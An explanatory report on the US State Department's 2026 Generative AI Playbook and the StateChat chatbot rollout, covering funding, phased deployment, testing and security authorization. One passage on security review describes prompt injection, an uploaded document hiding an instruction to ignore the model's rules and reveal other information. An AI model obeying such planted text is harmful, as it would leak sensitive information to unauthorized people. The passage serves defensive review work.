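# The US State Department's Generative AI Playbook and the StateChat Rollout

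## What did the State Department publish, and why?

The US State Department published the *Generative AI Playbook* in July 2026 as a guide for other federal agencies that want to build generative AI tools and get their staff to use them. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a request, using patterns learned from large amounts of data. The guide is based only on the department's experience with StateChat, an internal chatbot introduced in 2024 that had more than 62,000 users by June 2026. In it, the department describes how it built and tested the tool, took it through security review and spread it across offices and embassies, with advice for other agencies at each step.

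The State Department released the playbook quietly, according to Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026), which noted that the Department of Homeland Security had published its own guide in 2025. Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, placed the release in the week before July 27. Bordoloi (2026), in *State Department Shares GenAI Playbook to Guide Federal AI Adoption*, listed the playbook's subjects as governance, deployment, workforce training and long-term adoption. In a joint letter introducing the playbook, Kelly Fletcher, the department's chief information officer, and Amy Ritualo, its acting chief data and AI officer, called it "a companion to you in your AI journey" (MeriTalk, *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*). They addressed agencies that are only exploring generative AI as well as those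 with projects to expand.

As chief information officer, Fletcher heads the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology, whose staff built StateChat. Under the State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual, the officer can also accept security risk on the department's computer systems, except those that handle certain intelligence material. The playbook is therefore an insiders' account. Insiders are well placed to report how long a security review took or which offices had to agree, but they are judging their own work when they assess whether the tool was worth having.

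The State Department qualified its advice. The main cautions appear in a rendition of its *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) in StratML, a machine-readable format for strategic plans. ChatGPT compiled the rendition from the department's PDF, so it indicates the playbook's content but not its exact wording, and it covers only three of the seven phases. According to the rendition, agencies should adapt the guidance to their own missions, legal powers, technology and risks, and should consult their legal, security, privacy, records, accessibility and purchasing offices before applying it. The department endorses no vendor whose product it mentions, and it presents StateChat as a case study, not a required technical design. Guides of this kind usually carry such notices, but they matter more here than in most because the advice comes from one tool in one department.

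### StateChat and the terms around it

StateChat is the interface where staff type requests and read replies written by a language model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build these models, and an agency can replace one with another while the chatbot keeps its name and users. The State Department has already done this. A headline on Nextgov's *State Department* page reports that it dropped Claude, Anthropic's model. An agency planning for a chatbot is therefore planning for at least an interface and a model, which can change at different speeds and under different contracts.

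StateChat and other applications run on what the department calls its enterprise AI platform, a shared set of secured models, data connections and development tools. MeriTalk reported that the platform came to include sandboxes, which are closed-off environments where technical experts and "citizen developers" can try out ideas, and secure programming connections to language models. The department advises other agencies to build a platform that can hold many products. According to the StratML rendition, the State Department designed its own platform this way from the start.

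The Center for Analytics, which the department created in 2019, led the work on both the chatbot and the platform. It organizes much of its work into what it calls campaigns, which are time-limited projects. In each one, users, technical staff and policy staff work on one problem together, so that they develop the rules for a tool while it is still being built.

StateChat is approved for sensitive but unclassified (SBU) information, which is government information that needs protection even though it is not classified. Much of the department's business involves SBU information, so a chatbot without this approval would be useful mainly for work that needs no protection. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, staff across some 270 embassies and consulates produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023. A cable is a formal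 written report or message between a post and headquarters. The fund argues that such material needs controls that public AI tools lack.

To handle such information, a system needs an authority to operate (ATO), an agency official's formal decision that its security risk is acceptable and it may run. Under FISMA, the federal information security law, agencies sort unclassified systems into three levels by how much harm a breach could do. StateChat has an ATO at FISMA High, the strictest level, which covers systems where that harm could be severe or catastrophic. Before it had the full ATO, a conditional one let the team move on to wider testing.

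Two more terms, "alpha test" and "beta test", come from the software industry. In an alpha test, a small group tries an early version to find basic faults. In a beta test, a larger group tries a better version so the builders can learn whether people find it useful. A tool that passes its alpha test can still fail its beta test, since plenty of secure, working government software goes unused.

Later documents on the same subject may use a different term for AI. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal cable in October 2026 ordered the department to use "super intelligence" in its emails, speeches, websites and official titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records. The cable followed a September presidential order. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes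 confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), that order attaches the new term to the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so only the name changes.

### A promise to the fund that paid

The State Department published the playbook in July 2026, fulfilling an early commitment tied to StateChat's funding. Part of that funding came from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), a federal fund run from the General Services Administration that pays for agencies' technology projects outside their yearly budgets. The TMF investment of $18.2 million began in May 2024. The fund's project description, *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*, lists what the department would do. It would fit generative AI into existing processes, write guidance and training on responsible use, run communications for the whole department and for particular groups, and "prepare an interagency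 playbook".

The Technology Modernization Fund said it paid for the project because a secure chatbot for a worldwide workforce needed purpose-built technology, oversight and training that ordinary agency budgets could not finance quickly. If every agency had to learn the same lessons on its own, the government would pay for them repeatedly. In its later account of the project, the fund describes shareable guidance as a way to extend the value of the investment to the entire federal government.

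Another reason for publishing the playbook was that the State Department, according to the StratML rendition, had found no ready-made method for taking generative AI from idea to daily use. It had to work out how to assess the privacy risks of a generative AI platform, keep records of text that a machine had helped to write, and let staff experiment without exposing data. It concluded that the existing disciplines of security, privacy, records and purchasing could handle these problems if the offices concerned worked on them together. This is useful for other agencies to know, since most already have such offices.

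Because of this origin, the playbook probably covers what worked more fully than what did not. A fund that spends outside the yearly budget has to show that its projects succeeded, and this one now presents the State Department as a model for the rest of government. The department was also reporting on its own success to the body that had financed it. According to Smith, the playbook does include complaints from regular users who saved no time, and it warns against drawing statistical inferences from the department's user survey.

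### Seven phases

The playbook introduces the subject with a short checklist for carrying out a generative AI project, then goes through the work phase by phase. Smith described each chapter as pairing the department's own experience with a checklist and a set of lessons. For example, within weeks of starting the alpha phase, according to the StratML rendition, the team had set up an office hour for questions, a feedback button, a weekly newsletter and an online community of users. The lesson for other agencies is to begin user support with the first testers rather than wait until the software is finished.

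An appendix lists other AI tools at the department, including Northstar, which analyzes media coverage, the SMART toolset for correspondence, and three developer environments called Proving Ground, Funhouse and Prompter API. The playbook also provides sample deliverables, which may be the part that busy officials use most.

The table below lists the department's suggested durations, as Smith reported them. The right-hand column summarizes the work of each phase, based on Smith, Nextgov and the StratML rendition. The AI agents in the sixth phase are AI systems that answer questions and also carry out steps in other software for a user.

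| Phase | Suggested duration | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | 2 to 3 years | Writes data and AI strategies, finds money and specialists, runs small pilots, sets up a shared platform |
| Alpha | 4 to 6 months | Builds a bare working version and tests it with a small group |
| Beta | 4 to 6 months | Widens access in stages, collects feedback, decides when testing ends |
| Launch | 4 to 6 weeks | Opens the tool to the whole agency under a plan that its leaders back |
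| Driving adoption | 6 to 8 months | Trains staff and fits the help to their skills and daily work |
| Deeper functionality | 4 to 6 months | Ties the tool into complex workflows and adds AI agents |
| Impact assessment | 6 to 8 weeks | Measures the effect |

The seven phases take roughly 44 to 65 months if done one after another. An agency that began on the day the playbook came out would finish its impact assessment between early 2030 and the end of 2031. Without the groundwork, the phases take 20 to 29 months, and the same agency would finish during 2028.

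These totals are probably too long, because some of the work can run in parallel. The StratML rendition neither requires nor forbids overlapping phases, but the department's experience suggests that they can overlap. Its FISMA High authorization took about a year. Alpha and beta together last eight to twelve months at the suggested pace, so an agency that began the authorization process on the first day of alpha could expect approval at the end of beta at the earliest. The conditional ATO allowed the State Department to make progress in the meantime. According to MeriTalk, the department also built the wider platform in parallel with StateChat.

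The dates also support this. In the rendition, alpha follows from the TMF money, which began in May 2024, and MeriTalk dates StateChat's deployment to the same year. That leaves at most eight months for alpha, beta and launch, while the playbook now recommends nine to thirteen. Either the stages overlapped or the department moved faster than it advises others to. The second would not be surprising, since people who have done something once tend to allow more time for it when advising others.

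Overlapping the steps does much less to shorten the groundwork, which takes up more than half of the total on either the short or the long estimate. An agency can start a prototype before its security papers are complete, but it will have a harder time starting one without money, specialists or agreed rules about its data. The State Department had a long lead here over most readers of its guide. It had founded the Center for Analytics five years before the TMF investment began, and had adopted a department-wide data strategy in 2021.

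## What did the department have in place before it built StateChat?

According to Nextgov's summary of the playbook's checklist, the State Department tells other agencies to write a data and AI strategy before they launch small pilots, and to set up an innovation office after the strategy. The department itself founded its innovation office, the Center for Analytics, first, in 2019. It adopted a data strategy in 2021 and an AI strategy only in 2023, after some of its staff had begun testing AI on real records. The advice may still be sound, since a strategy makes it easier to win over the bureaus that hold the data. But an agency with a capable data team probably doesn't need to wait until its strategy is finished.

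### Three strategies and an office

Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told staff when the 2021 data strategy was new that "we haven't done a good enough job making data available to you". *Machine Learning for Document Review and Searches* (Stein, 2023), a presentation on the department's records, quotes the remark. The problem mattered for StateChat because a chatbot can use only documents that software can reach and read. Under the strategy, the department prioritized buying new analytics tools and piloting AI (Government Executive, 2023). The same article described Blinken's backing as critical to the Center's efforts to build data skills inside the bureaus.

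The department's 2023 AI strategy applied the same approach to a newer technology. According to the StratML rendition of the State Department's playbook, the strategies together gave staff common priorities, gave the public a commitment to responsible AI, and left bureaus and posts room to carry out the plans in their own way. That flexibility is useful because a visa section and an arms-control office have little daily work in common.

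The combined data and AI strategy came out on September 30, 2025, about a year after StateChat opened to the whole department. It therefore could not have helped prepare for the chatbot, although the playbook covers it in the groundwork chapter. The strategy guided later work, and MeriTalk reported plans for a group to coordinate AI spending and prevent duplication, a register of AI risks, and a dashboard to track progress. The department also planned to share more data through Data.State, a platform that already held more than 1,400 data assets.

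Some of the department's data problems remained after five years of strategy. In slides for AGA DC's *From Exploration to Execution* (2026), a training event for government finance staff, department officials still described financial data on grants and contracts as scattered across multiple systems, and presented StateInsight, a tool meant to bring it together. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the diplomats' professional association, called data quality "the hardest problem" and wrote that colleagues still build workarounds for systems that do not connect.

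The Center for Analytics, which the chief data and AI officer leads, gave the department a standing team to work on such problems. Its task was to bring data into everyday decisions. Stein's 2023 slides place the Center in M/SS, the department's management strategy office, but it is now in the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology. This puts the people who build AI tools in the same bureau as those who run the department's networks and accept their security risks, which was a practical advantage for a project whose longest single task was a security review.

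### Twelve campaigns

Before StateChat, the Center ran twelve six-month campaigns. Some of them must have overlapped, because running them one after another would have taken six years, longer than the time between the Center's founding and the start of the StateChat investment.

A campaign team began by asking leaders and working-level staff what they needed. It examined how the work was being done, defined a solution and set goals. Then it tested early versions with small groups of the intended users, fixed the problems that came up, and recorded what worked and what failed for later teams. The team included policy staff, who could settle questions that no rule covered, such as who may see a translated document, before the developers finished.

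The method suited narrow tasks with a clear owner. An AI inventory from the State Department (2025) lists, for example, a crisis campaign in which staff used software to read scanned cables and look for gaps in crisis training, so that embassies would be better prepared for emergencies. StateChat, by contrast, was a general tool with tens of thousands of possible users. The campaigns mainly gave it a habit of early testing and a group of people who already knew one another's offices.

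### AI for Reports Modernization

One early generative AI campaign, AI for Reports Modernization, illustrates the value of the method, though the evidence for it is weak. The campaign helped the department meet a new federal accounting standard for leases. Starting in fiscal year 2024, agencies had to record most leases as both an asset and a debt. To do that, accountants need the dates, terms and payments in each lease agreement, and the State Department has more than 16,000 property leases worldwide.

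The team used software to turn documents into machine-readable text, translate them and extract the key data. According to the StratML rendition, it processed more than 115,000 documents and raised the accuracy of financial data by 28 percent. By the same account, the campaign saved staff 76,500 hours of work and the department $6 million in spending, and it let accountants track more than $800 million in lease debts. The rendition does not show how any of these figures were calculated, though some are more doubtful than others.

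The number of documents is a simple count and the lease liability is presumably a sum from the accounts, so anyone with access to the records could easily check both. The $800 million is also plausible. The department recorded about $3 billion of leases as property in its 2024 accounts, so the campaign would have covered a little over a quarter of that if the two amounts are comparable.

The savings of 76,500 hours and $6 million are estimates of what would have happened without the software. The hours work out to about 40 minutes per document, a believable time for a person to read a foreign lease and copy out its terms. The money works out to about $78 an hour, a believable cost for skilled staff or contractors. Most likely, someone multiplied the number of documents by an assumed reading time, then multiplied the resulting hours by an assumed rate. If so, the two figures are the same estimate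 expressed in hours and dollars, and it depends on whether staff would ever have read all 115,000 documents by hand.

The gain in accuracy is the hardest figure to interpret. It could describe a rise in the share of correct entries from 60 to 88 percent, for example, or from 70 to about 90 percent. It is also unclear which data the team checked, or what they checked it against.

Outside auditors did examine the lease data. In the *Independent Auditor's Report* published by the State Department's inspector general, the accounting firm Kearney & Company approved the 2024 financial statements as a whole but classed leases as a significant deficiency, meaning a weakness that leaders ought to address. The firm tested samples of leases and found "a significant number of exceptions", including amounts based on data that the lease agreements did not support. It pointed to staff at more than 200 overseas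 locations who entered the data with varying understanding of the rules. The department then corrected its statements. The auditors did not mention the campaign, and the faulty entries may have come from outside it. Their findings are compatible with a real improvement from a low starting point, but they make it hard to read "28 percent" as a sign that the data had become reliable.

According to the rendition, the campaign also received a "Best-in-Class" award. This appears to be one of 13 special awards that AGA, an association of government finance professionals, gave for fiscal year 2024 reports. AGA praised the department for "informative lease disclosures," for applying the new standard to an unusually large and varied set of leases, and for being candid about its remaining problems with internal controls. Because the award was for the financial report and AGA's citation does not mention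 AI, it is fair evidence that the accounting project succeeded but weak evidence of how much the software contributed.

The department has published a better-supported figure for another AI project. Federal rules require agencies to release permanently valuable classified records after 25 years unless a reviewer finds an exemption, and people used to read the department's cables one by one. Slides from the State Department (2024) describe a three-month pilot in which staff trained a model on past decisions by human reviewers. They chose cables because these have a uniform structure and were easy to obtain. According to FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*, the model matched the human reviewers 97 to 99 percent of the time on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, and staff hours fell by at least 60 percent. Agreement with human reviewers is an imperfect standard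 because they make mistakes too, but another agency could repeat the comparison on its own records.

The lease team could have done something similar by having accountants read a random sample of agreements before and after the software was introduced. In its slides for AGA DC, the department's controller's office recommends defining measures of success and baselines in the first 90 days, before running any pilot. Agencies that copy the campaign method would benefit from adding this step.

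### $18.2 million from outside the yearly budget

By late 2023 the department had finished several AI campaigns and wanted to attempt something larger. Starting in May 2024, it received $18.2 million from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which paid for computing infrastructure, specialist staff, secure connections to language models, controlled environments for developers, and opening StateChat to the whole department. The TMF also lists training and rules for responsible use among the results. Its account does not break down the sum by purpose, so another agency cannot tell from it what the chatbot alone cost. The investment comes to about $290 for each of the 62,000 users, but the full cost was higher because the fund supplied only part of the money.

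The budget calendar supports the fund's argument that ordinary budgets were too slow for the project, though the fund has an interest in making that argument because slow budgets are the reason it exists. Agencies normally send their budget requests to the White House about a year before the fiscal year begins on October 1. On that timetable, a proposal that took shape in late 2023 would have brought in new money in October 2025 at the earliest, when StateChat had already been in general use for a year.

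Annual funding can also be lost before it is spent. The State Department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) records that in August 2025 the president asked Congress to cancel $913 million for diplomatic work. The department could not spend the money while the request was pending, and the money expired at the end of the fiscal year. In the same year, Congress funded the government through a continuing act, which mostly carries existing spending forward and is poorly suited to starting new projects.

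The department could probably have afforded this amount without the TMF. Its Capital Investment Fund, an account it uses for technology, had $389 million for 2025, and the TMF investment equals less than 5 percent of that. In principle, leaders could have taken the money from other projects, but using the TMF was faster and avoided a quarrel over which existing system should lose its funding to an unproven chatbot.

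According to the Technology Modernization Fund's project record, the department has received the whole sum and committed all of it, with no delays or cost overruns. The record lists repayment at 40 percent, or about $7.3 million if that is a share of the total, and shows that the investment drew on the American Rescue Plan, the pandemic relief law of 2021. A one-time investment can build a system, but someone must keep paying for models, computing and staff after the money is spent. The playbook therefore recommends outside funding for moving a promising pilot into regular use. An agency that applies for it should already know which part of its own budget will take over.

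### A platform for more than one chatbot

The department could have spent the money on StateChat alone, but it wanted the enterprise AI platform to carry other tools as well.

Suppose an embassy wants a program that sorts incoming letters by subject. Without a shared platform, its developers would need a contract with a company that supplies a language model, a security approval for the new system, and permission to connect it to the letters. The approval alone could take longer than writing the program. With the platform, much of this is already in place. The developers can reach a model inside the secured system through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They still need authorization for the data and must follow the department's rules of behavior.

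This works only if officials write the approvals and contracts broadly enough at the start. According to the StratML rendition, the department framed its security controls and contracts so that applications, and even experiments, could use live department data from the outset when authorized. A contract for "a chatbot" might not have covered a tool that searches leases or drafts crisis notices. CDO Magazine's *US State Department Seeks Customizable GenAI Models* (August 2024) reported that the department was also looking for outside models it could adapt to various kinds of work and to data at different classification levels.

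Because the approval was broad, security reviewers could not examine in advance every tool it would cover, as they could with a single chatbot. The department therefore required builders to obtain tools and data through set procedures, so that the Center could see what people were making. This moved some of the scrutiny from the original approval to the daily running of the platform, and it worked only while someone had time to check.

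Builders can get access in three main ways. Proving Ground and Funhouse are self-service test environments that the Center manages, and Prompter API, as its name suggests, connects other programs to the models. The "citizen developers" in the playbook passage that MeriTalk quoted are people who aren't professional programmers but build tools for their own work, such as a consular officer who automates a weekly report.

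The contributor to The Foreign Service Journal welcomed this choice of environments on security grounds. When official tools do not meet their needs, staff turn to personal devices and consumer accounts, where the department cannot protect its information. The contributor therefore considered a permissive test environment inside the secured network safer than a strict one that people avoid.

More than 120 projects have used the platform, including crisis-management tools for urgent and life-threatening situations. That is a respectable number for infrastructure that might have served only one product, but it may include abandoned experiments as well as tools that embassies depend on. Another agency judging the platform would want to know how many of the projects are still in use and how many people use them.

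The same magazine article also argues against building so much. The contributor wrote that diplomats were already saving time with tools that "aren't custom builds with seven-figure price tags". One was Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which the department already had in an approved Google Workspace environment, according to The Foreign Service Journal. This is a serious objection to a custom chatbot, since an agency's approved office suite may include a usable assistant. It is a weaker objection to the platform, because the contributor also recommends Funhouse and Proving Ground, and the TMF money paid for test environments of this kind, among other things. The Energy Department has reached a similar conclusion about platforms, according to Nextgov, and includes its internal chatbot in a wider platform called Joulix.

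### Hiring and training

Expertise was harder to buy than infrastructure. The StateChat team needed product owners, developers, data scientists, security analysts, testers, trainers and communications staff, and few agencies have all of these to spare. The playbook advises agencies to obtain hiring authority and money early, build steady sources of people with scarce skills, and make the jobs attractive. It also advises them to train existing staff alongside the newcomers, so that outside experts do not replace the workforce.

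The department got some of its technical talent through fellowships. It worked with three federal fellowship programs, two universities and four major AI laboratories. The U.S. Digital Corps' *Leveraging AI to prevent international child abductions* describes a placement in which a data science fellow joined the team that helps American citizens overseas. Fellows bring recent technical training and add little to the agency's permanent payroll. Because they eventually leave, an agency should make sure that a permanent employee understands what they built.

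Eric Stein, whose presentation quoted Blinken on the data strategy, took the other route. He was already a senior manager in the department when he took the course on AI for government leaders described in the Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*. He then applied what he learned to declassification and public requests for records. An outside data scientist could have trained the cable model, but would have needed someone like Stein to explain which records were suitable and what a reviewer's decision meant. The Partnership runs the course and naturally presents him as a success, but the declassification pilot is good evidence that he was one.

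Training on a larger scale came with the rollout. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* reports that the department trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years, but that familiarity does not always bring confidence. The practitioners interviewed for The Foreign Service Journal had learned from one another rather than from courses. The Center has been building on this peer learning by supporting "AI champions", enthusiasts inside each bureau whom colleagues already know and can ask for help.

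All of this depends on keeping people who know the work. In 2025 the department closed offices and cut jobs in what it called its most significant reorganization since the Cold War. An agency in the same position could lose the staff who understand its records just as it hires specialists who need their help.

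## How was StateChat tested and cleared for sensitive information?

About 150 people took part in StateChat's alpha test, which ran for several weeks in 2024. According to the StratML rendition of the State Department playbook, the team wanted to know whether it could run a chatbot that met security standards, avoided unacceptable output such as abusive text, and worked well enough to show to more people. The chatbot had to work at embassies as well as in Washington, and it was far from certain that it would. Kelly Fletcher, the chief information officer, said at an industry event that internet service at some posts is slow and very expensive, MeriTalk reported.

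### The first testers

The department chose its testers for their knowledge. Some were AI specialists or worked in cybersecurity and responsible AI, and others came from offices with a say in governance and security. The group also included known heavy users of generative AI and staff who could judge whether the basic functions worked. They reported on whether they could log in, whether the system identified them correctly, how well it resisted attack, and whether the idea seemed worth pursuing. Including the governance offices was shrewd, because officials who have used a tool for some weeks are less likely to raise a surprise objection at the end.

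A group of 150 testers is likely to find common faults but miss rare ones. If a fault affects one user in 50, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one tester will encounter it. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only about 14 percent, though the fault would affect about 60 of StateChat's present users. These estimates treat the testers as typical staff, but they were specialists, who were probably quicker than most to spot a security hole and slower to notice a confusing instruction.

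The software they tried allowed each user only one conversation, which it deleted after 24 hours. Uploaded documents took hours to process, and the chatbot wasn't connected to any of the department's internal systems. Developers call this a minimum viable product, the least software that can show whether an idea works. According to Nextgov, the playbook recommends shipping such products. According to the rendition, a team should also start before it feels fully ready.

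Testers soon said they needed to upload documents and reach the department's own data. The team then put these needs ahead of features it had only assumed people would want. Fletcher described the same demand at the industry event, saying that staff "want to load 30 pages in Russian into a chatbot" and get a summary in English. The test showed which of the prototype's many shortcomings bothered people most, though the demand was perhaps predictable, since so much diplomatic work starts from a document that somebody else wrote.

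Both requests also made security more important. A chatbot that reads cables and internal reports could expose far more sensitive information than one that answers general questions and deletes them the next day, so the features that would make StateChat useful needed the strictest approval.

### Who did the work

The StateChat team began as a small, informal group and grew with the number of users. The playbook recommends six functions for a mature team, which the rendition describes as follows.

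| Function | People | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner | A leader from the business side | Sets the direction, ranks features, wins support from senior leaders |
| Application development | Platform engineers, data scientists | Builds the product |
| Platform and governance | Technologists, security analysts | Gets the platform authorized and runs it securely |
| Testing | AI testing specialists | Checks new functions against the required performance |
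| Customer success | Communications, training and change-management staff | Helps people start using the tool and get better at it |
| Innovation and research | AI and analytics specialists | Tries new technology and builds prototypes |

The product owner has the most influence over the others. In October 2026, Nextgov/FCW identified Erik Peterson of the Center for Analytics as StateChat's product owner for generative AI. The product owner turns what bureaus want into a list of features and asks senior leaders for help when another office blocks the work.

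The product owner also defines the performance standard that testers check against. This is sensible because someone who knows the work has to decide what is good enough. However, the product owner wants the product to launch and could unintentionally set the standard too low. A small agency could give several of the six functions to one person, but it should keep testing separate from development and have someone outside the team review the standard.

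### Three layers of testing

The department ran three kinds of test on each major release of the prototype. The first, functional testing, covered the software and its underlying systems. Engineers put StateChat under heavy load, confirmed that its security controls worked, and ran regression tests to check whether a new release had broken existing features. They also reviewed it against Section 508, the law that requires federal agencies to make their technology accessible to people with disabilities. An accessibility review could catch problems that sighted volunteers and checks of answer quality would miss, such as the loss of a hidden label that a blind officer's screen reader needs to find the upload button.

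AI performance testing mainly checked the answers, including their accuracy in context and any misinformation, but it also covered cybersecurity, reliability and interface design. If an officer uploaded the 30 pages of Russian and received a fluent English summary that turned a refusal into an agreement, StateChat would still pass a functional test, because the upload worked and a reply arrived. The officer, who can't read Russian, might be delighted with the summary too. Someone would have to compare it with the original to find the mistake.

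For user acceptance testing, the team brought in groups of prospective users to see whether the tool met their needs. The slow prototype shows why this was necessary. It might have produced a secure and accurate summary, but only after several hours, long after the meeting it was needed for. Unless the written requirements included a time limit, a user with a deadline would probably have been the first to report the delay as a fault.

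Because a chatbot accepts any text, all these tests together could cover only a sample of what people would ask. Their value depended heavily on whether that sample resembled real work. That is a good reason to have foreign-policy staff help design the tests, as the department did.

### The independent evaluation

Before launch the department also relied heavily on specialists in independent testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what people need. The rendition lists these specialists among the department's internal partners, so they were independent of the developers but not of the department. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security's Blue Team, which helped with adversarial testing, was at least in a different bureau from StateChat's developers.

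The evaluators drew their criteria from two federal documents. One is Executive Order 13960, a presidential order from 2020 on trustworthy AI in government. The other is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published in 2023 as a voluntary guide. According to the rendition, they judged StateChat on seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

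- It does not endanger people or property.
- It withstands attacks and recovers from failures.
- People can find out how it works and what its answers mean.
- It protects personal information.
- It is "Fair with Contextual Accuracy Maintained", in the rendition's phrase.
- Somebody answers for it, and people can get information about it.
- It does the job it was built for, and does so consistently.

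A system cannot maximize all seven at once. For example, NIST warns that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and it leaves each organization to settle such conflicts openly. StateChat's prototype deleted every conversation after 24 hours, which protected privacy but also made the system less accountable by removing the evidence an investigator would need after a bad answer.

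The evaluators also tested StateChat against ten categories of risk that they had adapted to diplomatic work. The rendition doesn't name the categories, which other agencies could have used as a starting point for their own lists.

Six of the seven characteristics match NIST's wording. The exception is fairness, which is "fair with harmful bias managed" in NIST's framework. Replacing harmful bias with contextual accuracy affects what a tester has to do.

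Testers look for harmful bias by comparing how a system treats different people. A tester might ask StateChat to draft two performance reviews from the same record of work, changing only the employee's name from Michael to Maria. Both drafts could be factually correct while one is warmer than the other. Checking each draft only for accuracy would miss this difference, so the tester would need to compare the drafts with each other and repeat the test with many names.

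A test of contextual accuracy checks for answers that are wrong for the setting. Most newspapers would accept a draft that refers to "Myanmar," but the US government officially calls the country Burma. That error would matter a good deal to a diplomat, and a comparison between groups of people would never reveal it. The department therefore had good reason to add contextual accuracy, but it could have done so without dropping harmful bias.

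The reason for the change is uncertain. The new wording may have come from Executive Order 13960, which emphasizes accuracy in the specific use an agency adopts AI for. Politics may also have played a part, since the White House asked NIST in its July 2025 AI action plan to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The evaluators may also have continued to compare groups under another heading, such as validity. NIST suggests that organizations record which risks or characteristics they will not measure and why, and such a record would settle the question.

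### Which results are public

The State Department has described how it tested StateChat and said that the tool went ahead after testing. Neither the rendition nor the news coverage of the playbook contains an accuracy score, a rate of false statements, or a result for any of the seven characteristics or ten risk categories. Both also omit the number of faults testers found and the conditions attached to the first security approval.

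The department has good reason to keep some of this secret, since a list of attacks that nearly worked would help future attackers. Accuracy figures don't pose the same risk, and the department has published one before, for the model that reviewed old cables for release. A 2024 score for StateChat would be a poor guide to the models it uses now, but the test method and pass mark would still be useful. So would the sample size, because even if testers check 300 answers and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which is a lot of errors for a tool with tens of thousands of users.

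One of the tools for testing StateChat is the Evals Suite, which is used to test the chatbot's answers and monitor them over time. It is part of Foundry, a platform from the data-analysis company Palantir that supports StateChat. In its *Brand Name Justification* (2025), which explains why it wanted to buy this kind of software only from Palantir, the State Department called the suite critical for "high-fidelity, bias-free responses". So in 2025 the department still regarded bias as something to test for, regardless of the playbook's later wording.

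The document contains no results to support "bias-free", and few people who test language models would promise that much. Its purpose was to show that no competing product would meet the department's needs, so the department had a reason to praise the one it chose. The document's figures are also inconsistent. It says the department received 42 responses from industry and rejected 19, then 21, then two, which leaves none, but it then compares "the remaining three". The Evals Suite may well be good, but an agency that uses it is checking a product with tools from the same supplier, so it should have somebody else test a sample of the answers.

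### A year to reach FISMA High

An agency assigns a system one of three FISMA levels by rating the possible harm if its information were leaked, altered or made unavailable. It rates each case separately, and the worst rating sets the level for the whole system. NIST's baselines contain 370 security controls for a high system, 287 for a moderate one and 149 for a low one. Some controls are simple, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins. Others take weeks, such as having an independent team try to break in, which only the high baseline includes.

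Staff have to put each control in place, write down how it works and have assessors check it before an official can decide whether to grant the authorization. The process took the State Department about a year, even though its cybersecurity and governance teams were involved from the start.

Reviewers of a language model must also consider questions that seldom arose with older systems. For example, an uploaded document might contain a hidden instruction to ignore the model's rules and reveal other information. An ordinary database would store that instruction as text, but a language model may follow it. According to the rendition, several cybersecurity teams examined whether the prototype could safely handle sensitive information in realistic work.

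*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of military software from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the federal compliance process behind approvals like this a major barrier to getting new technology to the people who need it. It cited complaints that the process is slow and duplicative. FedRAMP, a federal program, is meant to reduce the duplication by certifying cloud services so that one agency can reuse much of another's security review.

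FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* listing shows a certification at the high level, dated November 19, 2024, and 23 reuses. StateChat had opened to the whole department a few months earlier. If it runs on this service, the State Department may have had to do review work that an agency starting today could mostly skip. The later agency would still have to secure anything it added, such as its own data connections and user accounts. But it should treat the State Department's year as a rough upper estimate and ask early which approvals it can reuse.

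The alpha tests helped StateChat get a conditional authority to operate, which let the team continue into beta testing with a larger group. This kind of approval lets a system run within limits set by an official, such as a maximum number of users or a deadline for fixing known faults.

This conditional approval may have mattered more than the playbook's sequence of phases suggests. Smith reported that a survey in late August 2025 followed a year of department-wide use, so StateChat must have opened to everyone around August 2024, only three months after funding from the Technology Modernization Fund began. If the yearlong review began at about the same time as the funding, it ended around May 2025, and thousands of people used StateChat under a conditional approval for most of a year. Otherwise, the review must have begun in 2023, before the main investment. The published accounts do not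 date either approval, so both are possible.

An agency that copies the department's schedule needs to know which of these happened, because that determines whether it can open its chatbot to everyone during the review, if an official will accept that risk, or has to start the review well before it has most of the money.

Full approval let StateChat use cables, internal reports and files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents. The approval covered several categories of sensitive but unclassified information. Staff also had a rule they could remember, because they no longer had to decide whether each paragraph was sensitive before pasting it in.

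Connecting these sources could expose restricted files. For example, an embassy's SharePoint site may hold a personnel complaint that only three people are allowed to read. If the chatbot ignores those permissions, it could quote the complaint to someone else who asks an innocent question about the office. The department's justification for buying Palantir's software lists the ability to maintain such restrictions across systems as a security benefit. Agencies should test whether the restrictions hold with real permissions before they connect anything, since old shared folders are often open to more people than their owners realize.

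### Fast approval or high approval

The department could have opened StateChat sooner by seeking a lower level of approval. According to the rendition, that would have limited the tool to material that was neither classified nor sensitive. Staff could have used it to polish a speech or summarize a newspaper article, but not to work on a cable. The department judged that these limits would have held back adoption and removed most of the reason for building the tool.

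The choice depends on how long the agency will use the tool. Suppose a low approval takes three months and a high one takes twelve, and that access to sensitive data makes the tool twice as useful each month. The tool with the high approval starts nine months later, but catches up in total value 21 months after the work began. If sensitive data makes the tool four times as useful, it catches up after 15 months. An agency that expects to keep its chatbot for several years should therefore usually accept the longer review if its staff work with sensitive material. An agency whose work is mostly public has less to gain.

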